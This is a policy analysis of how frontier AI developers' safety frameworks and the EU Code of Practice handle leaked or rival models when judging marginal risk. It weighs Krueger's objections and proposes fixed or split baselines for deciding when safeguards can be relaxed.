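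Anthropic has moved furthest towards taking competitors into account. According to Williams and colleagues, its 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it added a broader clause allowing it to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change by an Anthropic employee, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

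On December 2, Anthropic listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, as current. The company no longer promises to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace.

In exchange, Anthropic's regular risk reports must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If that risk is high across the industry and Anthropic goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive can't approve the report without the agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps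 oversee the company.

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judges this against a fixed baseline, such as a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a leak in 2026 would not move the threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses different baselines at different stages. The company compares a model with a world without generative AI to decide whether the model's capabilities for misuse have reached a critical level. But it may consider other public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company regards the risk added by its own release as probably low. It may also lower the recommended security level for a model whose capabilities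 are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security. After a leak, a new Google model could therefore still count as dangerous but receive less protection.

These rules mostly concern what rivals choose to do, and some cover leaks more clearly than others. A company whose model is stolen has not released anything and may have had excellent safeguards, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's rule would apply. If it did, OpenAI's promise to remain more protective would mean little, because a leaked file has no lasting safeguards. Google DeepMind refers to "publicly available" models, which more naturally includes leaked ones.

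### When lower safeguards leave the risk unchanged

Williams and colleagues argue that before a company lowers its safeguards to match a rival's, it needs to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous, that it lacks equivalent safeguards, and that the change will not meaningfully increase the total risk. The first two are usually hard to establish because companies reveal little about their models. A leak makes both much easier, because outsiders can test the model themselves and know that the developer's filters and monitoring no longer apply.

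Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which adding a second, equally capable model would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they show how a new model can add risk even if it is no more capable than one already in circulation.

First, people who want to cause harm must know that the other model exists and can help them. This is more likely with a leaked model than with an obscure open-weight one, because the leak would probably attract a lot of publicity. Even so, some people would just use the chatbot they already know. If its developer had removed the safeguards because of the leak, these users might discover an ability they would never have looked for elsewhere.

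They must also be able to switch to the other model easily. Williams and colleagues think this is usually true, but less so when moving from a closed model to an open one. Running a very large leaked model requires a server full of expensive chips, while using a hosted chatbot requires only a web browser. Suppose that 1,000 people want to misuse a model and 50 of them can run the leaked one. If a company then offers an equally capable chatbot without safeguards, the other 950 gain the same ability. *F*(*t*), the greatest capability available to any misuser, stays the same, but twenty times as many people can use it.

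Anthropic explained in its May 2025 policy why it was not protecting its models against the most sophisticated insiders. The biological threat it had in mind involved many people having access to unguarded models, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access.

Finally, using both models together must bring no additional benefit. Suppose a task has five steps and each model can do four of them, but not the same four. Neither model can complete the task alone, but someone with both can. A new model could therefore add considerable risk even if its average score were lower than the leaked model's.

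All three conditions concern misuse. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, become more common as more people use poorly protected models. The risk of losing control of an AI system may also add up across models. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of causing a loss of control, the combined chance is almost 2 percent. A leaked model therefore doesn't justify relaxing protections against accidents or loss of control.

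### Krueger's objections and the cost of useless protection

David Krueger, a machine learning professor, argued in 2026 that developers should never use marginal risk to justify dangerous systems. He compares developers who do this to a careless laboratory that has a 1 percent chance each month of causing a pandemic, and whose conduct doesn't become acceptable because another laboratory is just as careless.

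The conclusion is right, but calculating the marginal risk also leads to it. One such laboratory has an 11 percent chance of causing a pandemic within a year, and two have a 21 percent chance, so the second adds nearly as much risk as the first. Misuse of a leaked model is different because an attacker may need only one model, so a second may add no risk.

Krueger also rejects the excuse that everyone else is doing it. An example from Williams and colleagues supports this objection even when no single contribution changes the outcome. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable. Similarly, several developers could each excuse their own unprotected model by pointing to the others, although the danger would disappear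 if they all protected their models.

Krueger thinks developers should agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and that comparisons with rivals make such an agreement harder. This objection is strong when the comparison is with a rival's hosted model, because the rival could still improve the model's safeguards or withdraw it. It is weaker for a leaked model, which no agreement can bring back. Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed" by other systems, and the risks from a leaked model fit that description much better than those from a competitor's product.

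Krueger objects that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total, and that a share this large can't be ignored if the risk is human extinction. Krueger acknowledges that this estimate overstates the marginal risk, partly because the developers' risks are related. The estimate is also less useful for judging misuse after a leak, when one more model could add much less than a tenth of the total risk.

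The other objection is that a company can make any increase look acceptable by taking smaller steps. If ten companies each add 1 percent to the total risk every month, the total grows by about 10 percent a month and more than triples in a year. This objection still applies after a leak, because companies can add small steps to the higher baseline just as easily. Limiting how much risk all developers together may add in a year would help more than limiting each release.

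The main reply to Krueger is that safeguards are wasteful once they no longer reduce harm, because they cost money and sometimes block legitimate requests. If every would-be attacker can easily use a leaked model, a filter on a new model inconveniences vaccine researchers without preventing attacks. The company could do more good by paying for better defences against the attack.

This reply is correct when the protection has become useless, but a company has a financial interest in reaching that conclusion. Williams and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could bias its judgement. They also note that weakening a safeguard could increase the company's legal liability, since it could hardly claim not to have foreseen a risk it once guarded against. The burden of proof should therefore be on the company that wants to remove the protection.

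### The European exemption

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI is a set of voluntary commitments that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 6 requires developers to protect the most powerful models against theft and unauthorised release. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters (including weights) are "publicly available for download". The duty to protect a model lasts "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted".

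Commitment 6 does not specify who must have made the other model available. Read literally, it covers a leaked model on a public file-sharing network but not a secretly stolen one. The wording supports this reading, because Commitment 6 refers only to availability, while elsewhere the code refers to models "released under a free and open-source license", which would exclude a leaked model.

On this reading, the leak of one very capable model could immediately exempt every weaker model from the code's security requirements, possibly including older models in the affected developer's archive. It would also be odd for an unauthorised release to end the duty to protect the stolen model, since Commitment 6 is meant partly to prevent such releases.

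The case against a literal reading is that developers who sign the code agree to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing large-scale risks. This aim supports the exemption if nearly everyone who might steal a weaker model could easily get the leaked one and would find it more useful. It does not if takedowns have made the leaked model hard to find, or if the "inferior" model is better at something dangerous. For example, a specialised biology model could be worse than the leaked model at most tasks but more useful for designing a pathogen.

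There appears to be no official guidance on whether a leaked model counts. The European Commission's AI Office could settle this, since signatories agree to follow its guidance on interpreting these commitments. Until it does, a developer would be wise not to rely on the exemption after a leak, particularly for a model with unusual abilities in biology.

The exemption covers only security against theft and unauthorised release. A developer must still use filters and other safeguards on a model it offers to customers. Developers must define levels of risk by what their own models can do, although they may also study other models on the market. Williams and colleagues find it unclear whether the EU's rules let a company justify weaker safeguards by pointing to a competitor.

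### A fixed baseline, two figures or excluding leaked models

The simplest way to stop a leak from lowering the standard is to keep the baseline fixed, for example at the technology of 2023, so that the limit does not rise with each release. But the comparison becomes less useful over time. If a very dangerous model is freely available, a much weaker new model may still exceed the limit, even though withholding it may protect nobody. A fixed baseline also gets harder to test against, because researchers need a comparison group that works without modern AI, and ordinary web searches now often include AI-generated answers.

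Another option is to report the risk against both baselines, along with an estimate of the total. In the earlier example, the company would report that its model adds 0.05 points to the current risk and 0.45 points to the risk without modern AI, for a total of 0.55 percent. Readers could then see that the first figure is small partly because of a leak. Anthropic's current policy comes closest to this, although it does not require a figure for each baseline.

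Reporting alone does not limit risk, so Chen and Alaga recommend that developers also prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers would need to leave some room for leaks, because nobody can withdraw a leaked model. If the highest acceptable risk were 1 percent a year and a leak could add 0.3 percentage points, developers would have to keep the total at or below 0.7 percent before any leak.

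Regulators could instead exclude leaked models from the baseline. The new model in the example would then add 0.35 points and fail the test, as it did before the leak. This would prevent a company from using its own security failure to justify relaxing safeguards on its other models. But the calculation would ignore a model that attackers actually have, and the exclusion would make little difference once a deliberately published open-weight model matched the leaked one.

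A more accurate method is to include the leaked model in the baseline only for people who could realistically use it. In the example with 1,000 potential misusers, that would be only the 50 who could run it. The company might decide that its safeguards do little against well-funded groups but are still worth keeping because they stop amateurs. It would have to revise its estimate of who could run the model as hardware became cheaper and others began offering the model as a service.

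The best arrangement is probably to use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, as Google DeepMind does, and the comparison by type of user to decide which protections still help. A limit on the total risk would keep small increases from accumulating, but no single company can enforce one.

Any company that relaxes its safeguards after a leak also needs to decide when to restore them. OpenAI's rule sets no condition for doing so. If software companies have fixed most of the flaws the leaked model can find, a newer model that finds different ones would again add a great deal of risk, so safeguards would be worth restoring.
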